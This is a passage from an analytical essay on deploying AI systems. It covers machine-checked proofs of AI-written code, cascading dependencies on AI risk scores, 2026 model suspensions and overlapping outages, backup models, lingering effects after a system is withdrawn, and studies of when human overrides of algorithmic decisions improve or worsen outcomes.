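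The article's other objection is harder to answer. It accepts that the agents' code may be better than human code, but warns that when it fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it. Scenarios can show that a user who left the company still has access to its files, but not which of several thousand lines of code causes the fault. StrongDM's rules leave the agents to find it.

One reply is that programmers have been through this before with compilers, the programs that translate readable source code into machine instructions. An interviewee of Lyu and colleagues recalled that people distrusted compilers and wanted to check their output. Most eventually stopped. But a compiler follows fixed rules, and programmers can still change what a program does by editing the source code. An English specification leaves gaps that an agent fills with assumptions, so two agents may build different programs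 from the same text. The comparison will be more convincing if specifications come to determine a program's behaviour as completely as source code does.

### What tests and proofs can replace

Reading code isn't a very reliable way to find faults. Reviewers usually read code that somebody else wrote. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants missed a third of the errors in such code, even though it was short and they knew it contained errors. About one in eight of the places they marked as errors was correct. If a machine can check the result more thoroughly, requiring a person to read it may seem pointless.

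A test runs a program on particular inputs, so it can miss a fault that only other inputs trigger. A machine-checked proof covers every input within a stated range. Experts used to need years to write such proofs for real software, but AI models can now do much of the work. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) wrote that he would much rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. A small, well-tested program called a proof checker rejects any invalid step, so it doesn't matter if the AI makes things up while writing the proof.

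In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs, demonstrated this on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents Claude's proofs of security properties in 123 widely used open-source libraries. The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. They converted each test into a formal statement that the program would not crash on any input below a certain size, and Claude then proved the statement. OpenNET (2026), a Russian software news site, reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of errors that the fuzz tests had missed.

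Nobody could have achieved this by reading. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the length of the proofs in its title. People don't need to read those either, but they do need to trust the proof checker and understand the statement it has checked. For a deployer worried about crashes and the security holes that often come with them, a checked proof is much better evidence than a reviewer's signature.

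### What they leave out

The guarantee covers only the statement proved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) specifies that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library, and inputs of less than 64 megabytes. They also assume a simplified model of the processor and operating system. Within those limits, the program won't crash, but it may still do the wrong thing. The insurer's payment program could award every customer £900 and still satisfy a no-crash proof.

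Mistakes of that kind are called logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that they break the implicit rules for how software should work and rarely cause the kind of failure that automated tools detect. Wayne, who teaches one of the languages used for proofs about software and generally recommends it, writes in *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026) that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". Somebody therefore has to state the rule before a proof can catch a bug that breaks it.

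Proofs can cover much more than crashes if there is a precise rule to check against. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a common method of compressing data, follows its published standard, which was already precise. Few deployers have such a standard for what counts as a fair insurance payment or an urgent housing application, and to write one they would have to settle questions they have so far left to the judgement of experienced staff.

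People therefore still have the specification to read. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. Their employer sells help with that, but the point doesn't depend on trusting them, because a proof checker can't determine whether a statement is the one the deployer needed. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the method but still isn't reassured when he hears that a system is "formally verified", because people mean many different things by it. Still, a specification is usually far shorter than the program and its proof, so a person has a realistic chance of understanding it.

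A proof also doesn't help people repair or redesign the program without the AI, because it shows that the program has a certain property but doesn't explain how the program works. By OpenNET's figures, a program of 18,000 machine instructions has a proof of about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. The proof no longer applies once the program is changed, so a developer without the AI would have to understand the code, make the change, and then either do without a proof or spend a very long time writing one by hand.

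How much this matters depends on how soon the software has to change. Generated code keeps running after the deployer switches off the AI that wrote it, whereas an AI system that decides each claim itself stops working. A deployer whose software has been thoroughly tested or proved correct could therefore manage without the AI for months, as long as nothing around the software changes. A file compression program might go for years without an important change. The Finnish firm's tax program needed new rules whenever the law changed, so if an AI had written it and nobody could read it, the firm could have managed without the AI only until the next tax reform.

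## Automated dependencies that make switching off costly

Once other systems act automatically on an AI's output, a deployer that stops the AI may also stop systems that are working properly.

### From advice to input

A second hypothetical insurer uses an AI model to give each policyholder a risk score from 0 to 100. In the first year the score is only advice. The underwriter who prices each policy sees the score next to the customer's file at renewal. If a score of 85 looks absurd for a retired couple in a new bungalow, she ignores it.

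In the second year the IT department stores the scores in the customer database, where other programs can read them. The pricing software starts proposing renewal prices, adding half a per cent of the base price for each point. A customer with a base price of £400 and a score of 40 gets a proposal of £480. The underwriter approves nearly every proposal unchanged, so her managers let the software send the renewals itself.

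The fraud team uses the scores too. A clerk used to read each claim and decide which ones to send to an investigator. Now a program sends every claim from a customer who scores above 80 and clears the rest. The payment system still pays cleared claims each night, so it now depends on the risk model even though nobody has changed it.

The underwriter and the clerk were the two people who could have interrupted this chain. Switching off the model would have deprived them of a useful hint, but with them gone, it stops two programs that need the model's number to work.

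In the third year an analyst discovers that the scores for one district are far too high, and the head of underwriting suspends the model. The insurer renews 300 policies and pays 600 claims a day. What happens next depends on how the programmers set the software to handle a missing score, a case they may not have considered.

| If there is no score, the software | Renewals | Claims |
|---|---|---|
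| waits for one | 300 a day don't go out, and some customers lose their cover | 600 a day go unpaid |
| treats it as zero | The insurer undercharges by about £24,000 a day, if the average customer resembles the one above | The fraud check clears everything |
| uses the last stored score | Prices stay as they were, including the wrong ones | Checks stay as they were, including the wrong ones |

The last option looks the most comfortable because nothing stops. But it also means that the suspension has changed almost nothing for existing customers.

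Correcting a single case is also harder. If the underwriter lowers one couple's price by hand, the fraud program still reads their score of 85 and sends their next claim to an investigator. She would have to change the score itself, and to do that safely she would need to know which other programs use it.

AI providers have chains like this too. OpenAI (2026) traced errors in ChatGPT and other services on 23 July to failed network maintenance at one of its suppliers. After a first recovery, the supplier's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic caused a second wave of disruption for OpenAI's customers, who had probably never heard of the supplier.

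A failure can also look like a different problem to those who depend on the system. OpenAI (2026) reported that during an incident on 2 June, its coding agent Codex wrongly rejected requests with an error code that normally means the customer has sent too many. Customers who believed the error code would have looked for the fault in their own usage.

### Output, model or provider

The insurer depends on the AI in three ways, and it would need a different substitute for each.

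The pricing software needs a number for every customer, but that number doesn't have to come from this model, or from AI at all. An older scoring formula could supply it, and so could underwriters if there were enough of them.

It may also depend on how one model behaves. The fraud team chose its threshold of 80 because about 5% of claims came from customers above it, which gave the investigators 30 cases a day. Suppose a replacement model ranks customers equally well but gives generally higher scores, so that 12% of claims now come from customers above 80. The investigators get 72 cases a day, and prices rise although no customer has become riskier. Similarly, instructions written for one language model can go wrong when used with another.

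Finally, an AI deployment depends on a provider, which holds the accounts, runs the computers and answers to a government. A deployer can prepare for the loss of one model by keeping a second from the same company, but that won't help if the company's whole service fails.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5.21 pm Eastern time without specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and it disagreed that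 this justified a recall. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) appeared, so the account of its contents came from Anthropic.

The order didn't mention American customers, but they lost access to the models too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. To shut off a model for only some users, a provider has to be able to identify them.

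Anthropic posted notice of the suspension at 8.50 pm, about three and a half hours after the order came, according to the incident list of IsDown (2026), a site that tracks service outages. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) records that Amazon's cloud business, through which many companies use Anthropic's models, revoked access for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request.

Some deployers had a substitute ready. Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, had disabled Fable 5 by 11.04 pm and switched customers' custom agents to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, according to Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026). Netlify, a web hosting company, runs a gateway that passes customers' requests to AI models. According to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026), it told customers that requests to Fable 5 were failing and closed the incident on 15 June, more than two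 weeks before the model came back. Those customers presumably had to pick another model themselves.

*Suspending Fable 5 access*, an unsigned notice, describes the same split among Anthropic's direct customers. New sessions in its apps used another model automatically, but software that requested Fable 5 by name got an error until a developer changed it.

These notices don't cover how well the substitutes did the work. A writer at ServeTheHome, a site about server hardware, had a software project "stopped in its tracks" because the older Opus models were much less accurate at it. This is one person's experience, but it shows how a project can depend on a particular model's behaviour, since the work stopped even though the provider and a working model were still available.

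Opus 4.8, one of the older models, also had elevated errors about an hour after the suspension. IsDown gives no cause and lists errors on Opus models several times earlier that week, so the customers who had just moved to Opus 4.8 may not have been the cause. On 23 June, errors affected several Claude models at once, according to The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026).

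The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic had added safeguards in the meantime, so deployers who had waited got back a slightly different system. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the settlement as a fragile truce. A deployer would be unwise to assume that access can't be cut off again.

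### The outages of 3 September

Less than three months later, three providers had outages on the same Thursday morning. Claude began returning errors at 9.26 am Eastern time, and SpaceXAI's Grok failed a few minutes later. OpenAI reported problems with ChatGPT and Codex from 10.43 am. Ticong (2026) compared the companies' incident records in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* and found that all three services were affected at once for 93 minutes, until Claude recovered at 12.16 pm. Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google had not acknowledged an incident, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

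Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's timeline, which lists seven affected models, old and new. Opus 4.8, the model that had kept Notion's agents running in June, was one of the last two to recover. It was therefore little use as a fallback when the provider's infrastructure failed, though it had been good enough when the government withdrew two models.

The deployers whose actions are on record mostly waited. Pingoru's *Cursor incident* (2026) reports that Cursor, a coding tool that offers Anthropic's models among others, warned its users at 10.17 am that some of its agents' work might fail, and then monitored the recovery. Cursor's own incident lasted two and a quarter hours. A company that used Cursor could have lost its coding agents even if it had no contract with Anthropic.

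Duke IT's *AI* (2026) records a similar failure at Duke University in North Carolina. At 11.11 am the IT department confirmed that the fault lay with OpenAI and affected two campus services, ChatGPT Edu and DukeGPT. It told users that the vendor had not said when the fault would be fixed, and 18 minutes later it added that Claude was having problems as well. The notice offered no other way of working. That may be adequate for a university, where most people can write an essay or an email unaided for a few hours, but a hospital that relied on such services for urgent referrals would need an alternative.

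OpenAI warned afterwards that some people who control Codex remotely might have to pair their mobile devices again. The chore is small, but it shows that dependent systems don't always restart themselves when the AI returns.

Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises an analysis by the network-testing company Ookla of problem reports from American users. Ookla counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its usual number of reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, of which Claude had 39.

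The rise probably overstates the decline in reliability. Ookla calculated each service's usual number of complaints from the whole period of nearly 16 months. A service that gained many users would have more people to complain about each fault, so it would pass the threshold more often in the later months even if it was no less reliable. Reliability still matters to deployers, though, since Claude's users noticed serious trouble on 39 days out of 90.

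### The Pentagon's six months

The US Defense Department wanted to stop using Anthropic's model Claude but couldn't do so at once. According to press reports, Anthropic refused in February 2026 to lift its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products immediately, but allowed up to six months for departments such as Defense, where Claude was already in use in classified systems. Anthropic challenged the government's actions in court.

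Few organisations have more authority over their own systems than the department, and the decision came from the president, but the department still needed an alternative before it could act. The six-month deadline was political, so it doesn't show how long replacement takes. Even so, it contrasts with June, when the same government gave Anthropic's customers no notice.

A replacement also has to pass security checks, which an organisation can shorten only by accepting more risk. The Next Web's *Grok’s federal stall is undercutting SpaceX’s IPO growth story* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the Defense Secretary about giving Grok access to classified systems despite concerns at the National Security Agency and at the agency that handles much government purchasing. Access alone doesn't show that Grok took over any of Claude's work, but the dispute suggests that pressure to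 leave one provider can lead an organisation to accept another before its own experts are satisfied.

### What a second model can do

After the September outages, Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that companies should have "multi-model strategies, fallback workflows, and business continuity plans". A multi-model strategy is the easiest of the three to buy. Software sends each request to a main model and, if that fails, to a second one from another company. Ticong points out that engineers have to set this up in advance, or staff may find that the second model lacks the right permissions or the context of their work.

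A deployer with a tested second model can leave a provider that raises its prices or behaves badly, and its customers may never notice an outage. If a person decides to switch because the first model's answers are poor, that decision is a system-level override of the model.

Automatic switching, by contrast, involves no human decision. The software switches when it detects a fault, such as an error code or a missing reply. The second insurer's inflated scores arrived on time and in the right format, so the software would not have switched. Even if the head of underwriting had forced it to, she would have replaced one set of scores that nobody checks with another. And if the scores were wrong because of a faulty flood map, a second model using the same map would probably repeat the mistake.

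Switching between models can also weaken the human fallback. The Finnish accountants stopped checking a program because it was so reliable, and people may well stop checking a pair of models if each takes over when the other fails.

The quality of the work can also drop without anyone noticing. Notion announced its change of model, so its customers could at least watch for differences. A deployer whose software switches models without notice might learn only weeks later that a weaker model handled a tenth of its cases.

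### When both models fail together

Deployers add a second model as a backup in the hope that the two will rarely fail at the same time. Suppose each is unavailable for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours. If their failures are independent, both will be down for 1% of 1% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If half of each model's downtime instead comes from a shared cause, both will be down for about 44 hours a year, roughly 50 times as long, even though each model is as reliable as before.

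A deployer's main AI model and its backup might share a data centre. SpaceXAI blamed Grok's outage on its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its users and unnamed "compute partners". Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that Anthropic had agreed earlier in the year to lease computing power from SpaceXAI, and that Claude's trouble began at about the same time. A deployer that kept Grok as its backup for Claude could therefore have had both models running in buildings owned by the same firm.

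The link between the three incidents is unproven. Anthropic mentioned only an infrastructure issue and OpenAI a routing error, and no provider has connected the three. More usefully, CircleID points out that the link hardly matters to someone whose fallback is switching between a few outside providers, since separate faults on the same morning leave them just as stuck.

Even separate faults may not be independent. If one popular service fails, its users may rush to another and overload it. Companies also tend to change their systems during the working day, when demand is high, so their mistakes are likely to happen in the same hours. A government order could also disable several models at once. The June order named two models from one company, but an order covering a whole class of models could remove a deployer's first and second choices in one evening.

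Two models can both keep running and still make the same error, as with the flood map. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may become correlated when important institutions rely on shared models, infrastructure or decision pipelines. They write about disasters on a far larger scale, but their reasoning also applies to a single insurer and to the insurance industry, where rivals that bought their scores from one provider would all overcharge the same district.

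The overlapping outages in September may have disrupted automatic switching less than the headlines suggest. OpenAI described its fault as affecting ChatGPT and Codex. If the separate service that connects other companies' software to its models stayed up, a deployer could still have sent its requests there when Claude failed. Anyone relying on the ChatGPT website as a reserve would have had no working backup.

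### What remains after the system has gone

A deployer that replaces or removes all these connections may still not get back the organisation it had before. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) uses the title phrase for the institutional, social and technical remnants of an AI system that keep influencing decisions after the system is withdrawn.

Frimpong describes six kinds of debris. Data debris is the system's classifications, which stay in the organisation's records as if they were facts. Procedural debris is the workflow built around the system, such as checklists and escalation routes that staff still follow. Capability debris is much the same as skill erosion. The other three are damaged trust, responsibility that nobody has accepted, and lasting harm to the people the system treated unfairly.

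The second insurer could easily have all of these. Even if it deletes every risk score, customers in the overrated district will still have "investigated for fraud" on their files because the program sent their claims to an investigator. A new model trained on those files may then rate people in the district as suspicious. Staff might also keep treating the district as trouble long after they have forgotten where they got the idea. Frimpong adds that people have a reason to keep defending the old decisions, since admitting that the system was wrong invites blame.

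These mechanisms are plausible, but the paper documents only some of them. Its first case is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017. The tool learned from a decade of mostly male hires and marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Frimpong suggests that such a tool could have had a lasting effect on how Amazon's recruiters screen applicants, but says this is an inference, because no independently verified account shows what happened to their work afterwards. Frimpong takes the lack of such an account as a sign of how little organisations disclose once a system is gone. That may be right, but the account could also be missing because the tool had no lasting effect.

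The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is much better documented. From 2013 to 2019 the tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent benefit applications, and it counted dual nationality as a sign of risk. According to Frimpong, a parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families and had often made them repay tens of thousands of euros. Some went bankrupt. An indirect result was that youth-protection services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 instances. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and government reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

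Stopping the algorithm couldn't return a family's money or bring a child home. The algorithm was not solely to blame for this lasting harm, because much of it came from the authority's own conduct after a family was flagged. The inquiry found that this conduct had violated basic principles of the rule of law.

The Dutch evidence also covers only part of the theory. It documents lost trust, slow redress and lasting harm to families, but as Frimpong presents it, it doesn't show that officials kept using the algorithm's categories or that its flags distorted later decisions. The paper's abstract presents the two cases as demonstrating that decision categories and screening habits can persist after withdrawal, but neither case establishes this. The case of the Finnish accountants provides better evidence of lost capability.

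Frimpong proposes that organisations preserve a record of a system's decisions when they withdraw it, then review what went wrong and compensate the people it harmed. The second insurer could do this only if it had planned ahead. To refund the overcharged customers, it would need the score that the pricing software read at each renewal, and a database that keeps only the latest score wouldn't have it.

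## When removing an override is justified

People who can override a decision can also make it worse, and some deployers would get better results by deliberately taking that power away from their staff.

### Hiring managers and bail judges

Two studies of older statistical tools, much simpler than current AI, followed thousands of human decisions to see how they turned out.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for the same low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire anyone. Workers hired after the test arrived stayed about 25% longer. This mattered to the firms because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after weeks of paid training.

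A hire counted as an exception when the manager chose a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over either. Among the 445 managers, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people whose stays were 6% to 7% shorter, or about a week less on a typical stay.

A manager might make an exception because she noticed something in the interview that the test missed. If so, the people she chose should have stayed longer than those she passed over. Some of those passed over later got a job at the same place, so the two groups' lengths of stay could be compared. Green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants chosen ahead of them. Green applicants also seemed to outlast the yellow applicants chosen ahead of them, but that difference was small enough to be chance. The study's two main weaknesses are that managers weren't given discretion at random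 and that the data don't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where green applicants turned down an offer. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that a manager's judgement may be worth more in complex jobs.

Bail decisions are harder to assess. A detained defendant can't miss a court date or commit a new offence outside, so nobody finds out whether the judge was right to detain. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, addressed this problem by studying a large American city that assigned cases to judges more or less at random. An algorithm gave defendants points for factors such as previous arrests and recommended release or detention. The 62 judges overrode its recommendations in 18% of 37,855 cases.

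A strict judge sees less misconduct than a lenient one simply because she releases fewer people. The study therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, the study compared them with the 80% whom the algorithm scored as least risky. To estimate how people in the algorithm's group whom she had detained would have behaved, the researchers extrapolated from judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores.

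The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by tossing a coin. The other 10% beat it, apparently by using information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances.

The estimates are too imprecise to reliably identify the good judges and let only them override, even with about 600 cases per judge. Identifying good reviewers will be even harder for a deployer with fewer cases per reviewer. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so they had little chance to learn anything new about the defendant. People who meet the person they are deciding about may make better overrides.

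### Doctors working with current AI

In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that doctors who correct AI may soon make care worse. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they cite a review of 106 experiments in which combining people with AI improved results when the people were better at the task, but made results worse than the AI's alone when the AI was better.

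The more accurate an AI system is, the better people must be at picking out its errors for their overrides to avoid net harm. Suppose a doctor changes ten of a system's answers. She avoids net harm only if she corrects at least as many as she spoils, so at least five of the ten must have been wrong. If the system is right 70% of the time, ten answers picked at random will include three wrong ones on average, so she needs to choose only somewhat better than chance. If it is right 95% of the time, a random ten will include half a wrong answer on average, so she needs to be about ten times better than chance.

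A South Korean experiment suggests how hard it is to know when to override an AI. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors diagnosed 100 ear images, first alone and three months later with AI advice. The AI was right on 95 of the images. When doctors initially disagreed with the AI, they were right in 379 of the 395 cases where they then accepted its advice, but in only 33 of the 104 where they rejected it. The professors rejected the advice most often and finished with 90% accuracy, compared with 94% for the senior residents.

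The test favoured the AI somewhat. It included only images on which two specialists had agreed, which probably left out the hardest ones, and the AI gave no reasons for its answers. The doctors also spent a median of three seconds on each image, so the result is weak evidence about overrides made after careful thought.

Planning a patient's care is less clear-cut. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave 101 American physicians written cases of the kind generalists refer to specialists. Physicians assigned the AI model GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those without AI, but leading models working alone did better still. The physicians often left out good suggestions from the model. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have been better than either theirs or the model's, so the physicians must have contributed something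 the model missed.

That result supports restricting only part of the override. A clinic could let doctors add to the AI's plan freely but ask for a reason when they remove something. It would have to monitor the cost of extra tests, because the study's scoring penalised omissions but did not count that cost. It would also need the doctors' additions because, when tested alone, the AI systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, mostly by leaving something out.

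Two other experiments suggest that human involvement does less harm. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians who combined their own assessment with an AI system's reached 82% or 85% accuracy, depending on which assessment came first. The AI alone scored 90%, but the difference could be due to chance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), an AI system's answers led 46 dermatology physicians to correct 110 mistakes but also to abandon 23 right answers. A hospital that discourages overrides should expect physicians to abandon more right answers.

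Hospitals rarely know how good their doctors' overrides are. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied 389 radiologists at a large health system whose AI looked for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% in the second, either because they had learned when to trust it or because they had stopped checking. Individual rejection rates still ranged from almost none to about half. If their patients were similar, some of the radiologists must have been wrong. Follow-up scans would rarely show which ones, because only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days, and by then treatment might have changed what it showed.

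Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. Two of them have a financial interest, since Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, which Neal Khosla runs. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). He doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. His objection is fair for emergency care but doesn't address the narrower claim about reading images. The case for removing overrides is fairly strong for image reading and weaker for care plans, where doctors and models miss different things.

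### The price of keeping an override

Even a good override may cost too much. The first hypothetical insurer cut its team from 40 adjusters to six. Keeping the other 34 in reserve at £45,000 each would have cost £1.53 million a year. If the insurer had to suspend its AI system for ten working days once every five years, the reserve would cost £7.65 million per suspension and save 8,500 customers from waiting, or £900 per customer. Sending them all an advance payment would probably be cheaper, though a hospital can't compensate for a late diagnosis so easily.

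People can also use an override in panic. In the bail study, the judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to overreact after hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. They then detained more defendants the algorithm rated low-risk, with no detectable effect on misconduct. A manager might similarly suspend a good AI system after one alarming headline.

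### Lifts, fighter aircraft and a cockpit door

Lifts once had operators who controlled each trip with a lever. Automation removed only this control of single trips, and hardly anyone wants the operators back. A building manager can still take a lift out of service, and most people can then use the stairs. Engineers also know the main ways a lift can fail, and a mechanical brake stops a car that descends too fast, whatever the control system does. The insurer has no comparable safeguard on its payments, though it could build a crude one by capping the total the system may pay in a day.

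The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry a system that prevents crashes into the ground when pilots lose consciousness in a hard turn or fail to notice how low they are. The system compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain, and at the last moment it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. The system acts without the pilot's permission because an unconscious pilot couldn't give it, but a conscious pilot can still override it. The designers prioritized staying out of the pilot's way over preventing a crash, so the system acts very late and pilots seldom encounter it in normal flying.

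The cockpit door is the hardest of the three. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced doors. If the pilots were incapacitated, crew members outside could enter an emergency code to open the door. The design also let someone inside block the code for several minutes, because a hijacker might force a flight attendant to reveal it. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out and deliberately flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

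The crash supports the case for removal, since the person with the final say may be the one who intends harm. It also counts against removal, because the door's designers had denied the final say to people outside the cockpit in order to stop hijackers, and that left the captain unable to stop a danger inside it. Somebody always has the final say, so removing one person's override gives more power to somebody else. If the insurer stops adjusters from changing payments, the final say passes to whoever can change the system's settings, who may be an employee of the provider.

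### Why poor overrides don't rule out a shutdown

The studies of managers, judges and doctors compare human decisions with a system's across many ordinary cases, so they measure average accuracy. A deployer usually withdraws a whole system because many of its decisions may have gone wrong in the same way, or because conditions may have changed so much that nobody knows how it will perform. Good average accuracy on past cases is weak evidence about either situation. A deployer can therefore stop its staff from changing individual decisions and still need the power to switch the system off.

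Suppose the insurer's AI system decides 95% of 1,000 daily claims correctly, and adjusters would decide 85% correctly. Letting adjusters overrule the system will probably do harm. Then an update makes the system misjudge all 200 of the daily water damage claims. It now gets 760 claims right each day, while a full team of adjusters would get 850 right. If the fault lasts for ten of the year's 250 working days, the system's accuracy for the year is still 94%. The adjusters look unnecessary from that figure, but on those ten days the insurer would have done better to suspend the system, at least for water damage.

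This argument is sound, but it depends on someone noticing the fault. People who never decide individual cases may lose the skill to judge the system as a whole, much as the Finnish accountants no longer knew which figures were missing. How much this loss of skill matters depends on how the deployer learns about mistakes. A court eventually finds out whether a released defendant returned to court, so an analyst who has never decided a bail case can still measure the algorithm's errors among the people it releases. An insurer is never told what a ruined floor was worth, so it needs people who can value one to find the system's mistakes.

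The insurer can keep that skill without letting adjusters change payments. Each week, adjusters could value a sample of claims before seeing the system's answers, while customers still receive the amount the system decided. A growing gap between their values and the system's would also give early warning of a fault. Adjusters need a way to report a payment that looks wrong, because a cluster of reports may be the first sign of a wider problem.

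The argument also doesn't prove that people withdraw systems at the right times. Withdrawals are too rare for anyone to have measured their quality as Angelova and colleagues measured judges' overrides. The managers who order withdrawals may be just as prone to panic. But their mistakes are easier to limit if a suspension ends after a few days unless someone presents evidence for extending it.

### Green and Elish on overrides that exist only on paper

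Ben Green, a scholar who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Many policies let an agency use an algorithm as long as a person has the final say, but people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies expect. The requirement therefore gives the public false reassurance and helps agencies adopt algorithms they could not otherwise justify. Green would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works.

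Experiments partly support the case for removing an override. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study by Green and Chen in which an algorithm's advice made people's predictions more accurate, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm's own. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024), people were more willing to rely on an algorithm if they could adjust its recommendations. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were at their worst, and their decisions became less accurate overall.

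The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who is blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, makes a related complaint about medicine. A doctor using ultrasound sees what she takes to be a harmless thyroid cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If she accepts the AI's answer, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and the patient may suffer if the AI was right. Toro-Tobon argues that putting a clinician in the loop in this way shifts responsibility for the AI's safety from developers to doctors. The extra paperwork, like naviHealth's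 targets, also makes overriding harder than agreeing.

Both Green and Elish give a deployer reason to remove an override that doesn't work, but neither argument shows that the AI system should then run alone. The deployer could instead repair the override, for instance by giving staff more time, or not use the system. If it does remove the override, it should say who is responsible for mistakes from then on. Otherwise the blame may still fall on the nearest employee, who can no longer override the system.

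### Conditions for removal

A deployer can defend removing an override if it makes the decision explicitly, records it, limits the possible harm and can reverse it.

An explicit decision names the power that staff will lose. "Adjusters may no longer change payments under £2,000" is explicit, but a redesigned screen without an edit button isn't, even if it has the same effect. Someone accountable for the results should make the decision after asking staff how they use the power. When Boeing rewired the switches on the 737 MAX, the written procedures did not indicate what pilots would lose.

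The record should contain the evidence for removing the override and the conditions for restoring it. The insurer might note that its system beat the adjusters on 600 claims that experts had valued independently, and that adjusters will regain the override if the provider replaces the model or the weekly samples show errors above 6%. Without such a note, managers may keep citing the comparison after the model has been replaced.

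To limit harm, the deployer has to estimate how far a fault could spread before anyone stops it. If an error underpays 200 claims a day by £150 each and the insurer takes ten working days to notice, it will owe customers £300,000, which it can repay with an apology. A court can't give back ten days to someone it wrongly detained, so it needs stronger evidence before removing a judge's power to release people, even if the algorithm is more accurate on average.

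Removal is easiest to reverse if the deployer disables the control instead of deleting it and keeps people who know how to use it. The insurer could also start with a trial, removing the override from a random half of cases for three months and comparing the results. The trial would give it better evidence about its own adjusters than any study of judges or doctors, and the other half of cases would still have the override if the system failed.

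The cockpit door doesn't meet all of these conditions. The decision was explicit and recorded, but nobody outside can reverse it during a flight, and everyone on board could be harmed. Removing the override may still be justified, because an override from outside could let in hijackers, who could kill just as many people. After the Germanwings crash, European regulators recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times, but they didn't let people outside override the lock.

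## What laws and standards require of deployers

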